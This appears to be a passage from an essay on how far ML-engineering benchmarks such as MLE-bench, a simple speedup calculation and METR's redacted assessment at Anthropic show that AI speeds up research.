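The benchmarks test skills that an automated researcher could hardly do without. Anyone who trains models has to prepare data, fix broken code, notice overfitting and decide what to try next. The low scores of 2024 were therefore fairly good evidence that agents could not yet replace machine learning researchers. The evidence was not conclusive, because GPT-4o's medal rate varied elevenfold with its scaffold, and a poor result could have meant only that the tester had set up the agent badly.

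High scores support a much weaker conclusion, because they measure only some of the skills the job requires. Readers of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed a simple case in which coding takes half the time in a research project and AI speeds up nothing else. If AI makes coding ten times faster, a ten-day project takes five and a half days, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. The real limit may be higher, since AI can also help with reading, planning and analysis, but a benchmark of coding and training gives little evidence of how much.

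Direct evidence on research speed is more relevant to safety policies than benchmark scores are, but it is much harder to obtain. METR needed about 27 person-weeks of work and Anthropic's permission to see its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders cannot check most of what led METR to its estimate, whereas anyone with enough computing time can rerun MLE-bench on a new model and check the result.
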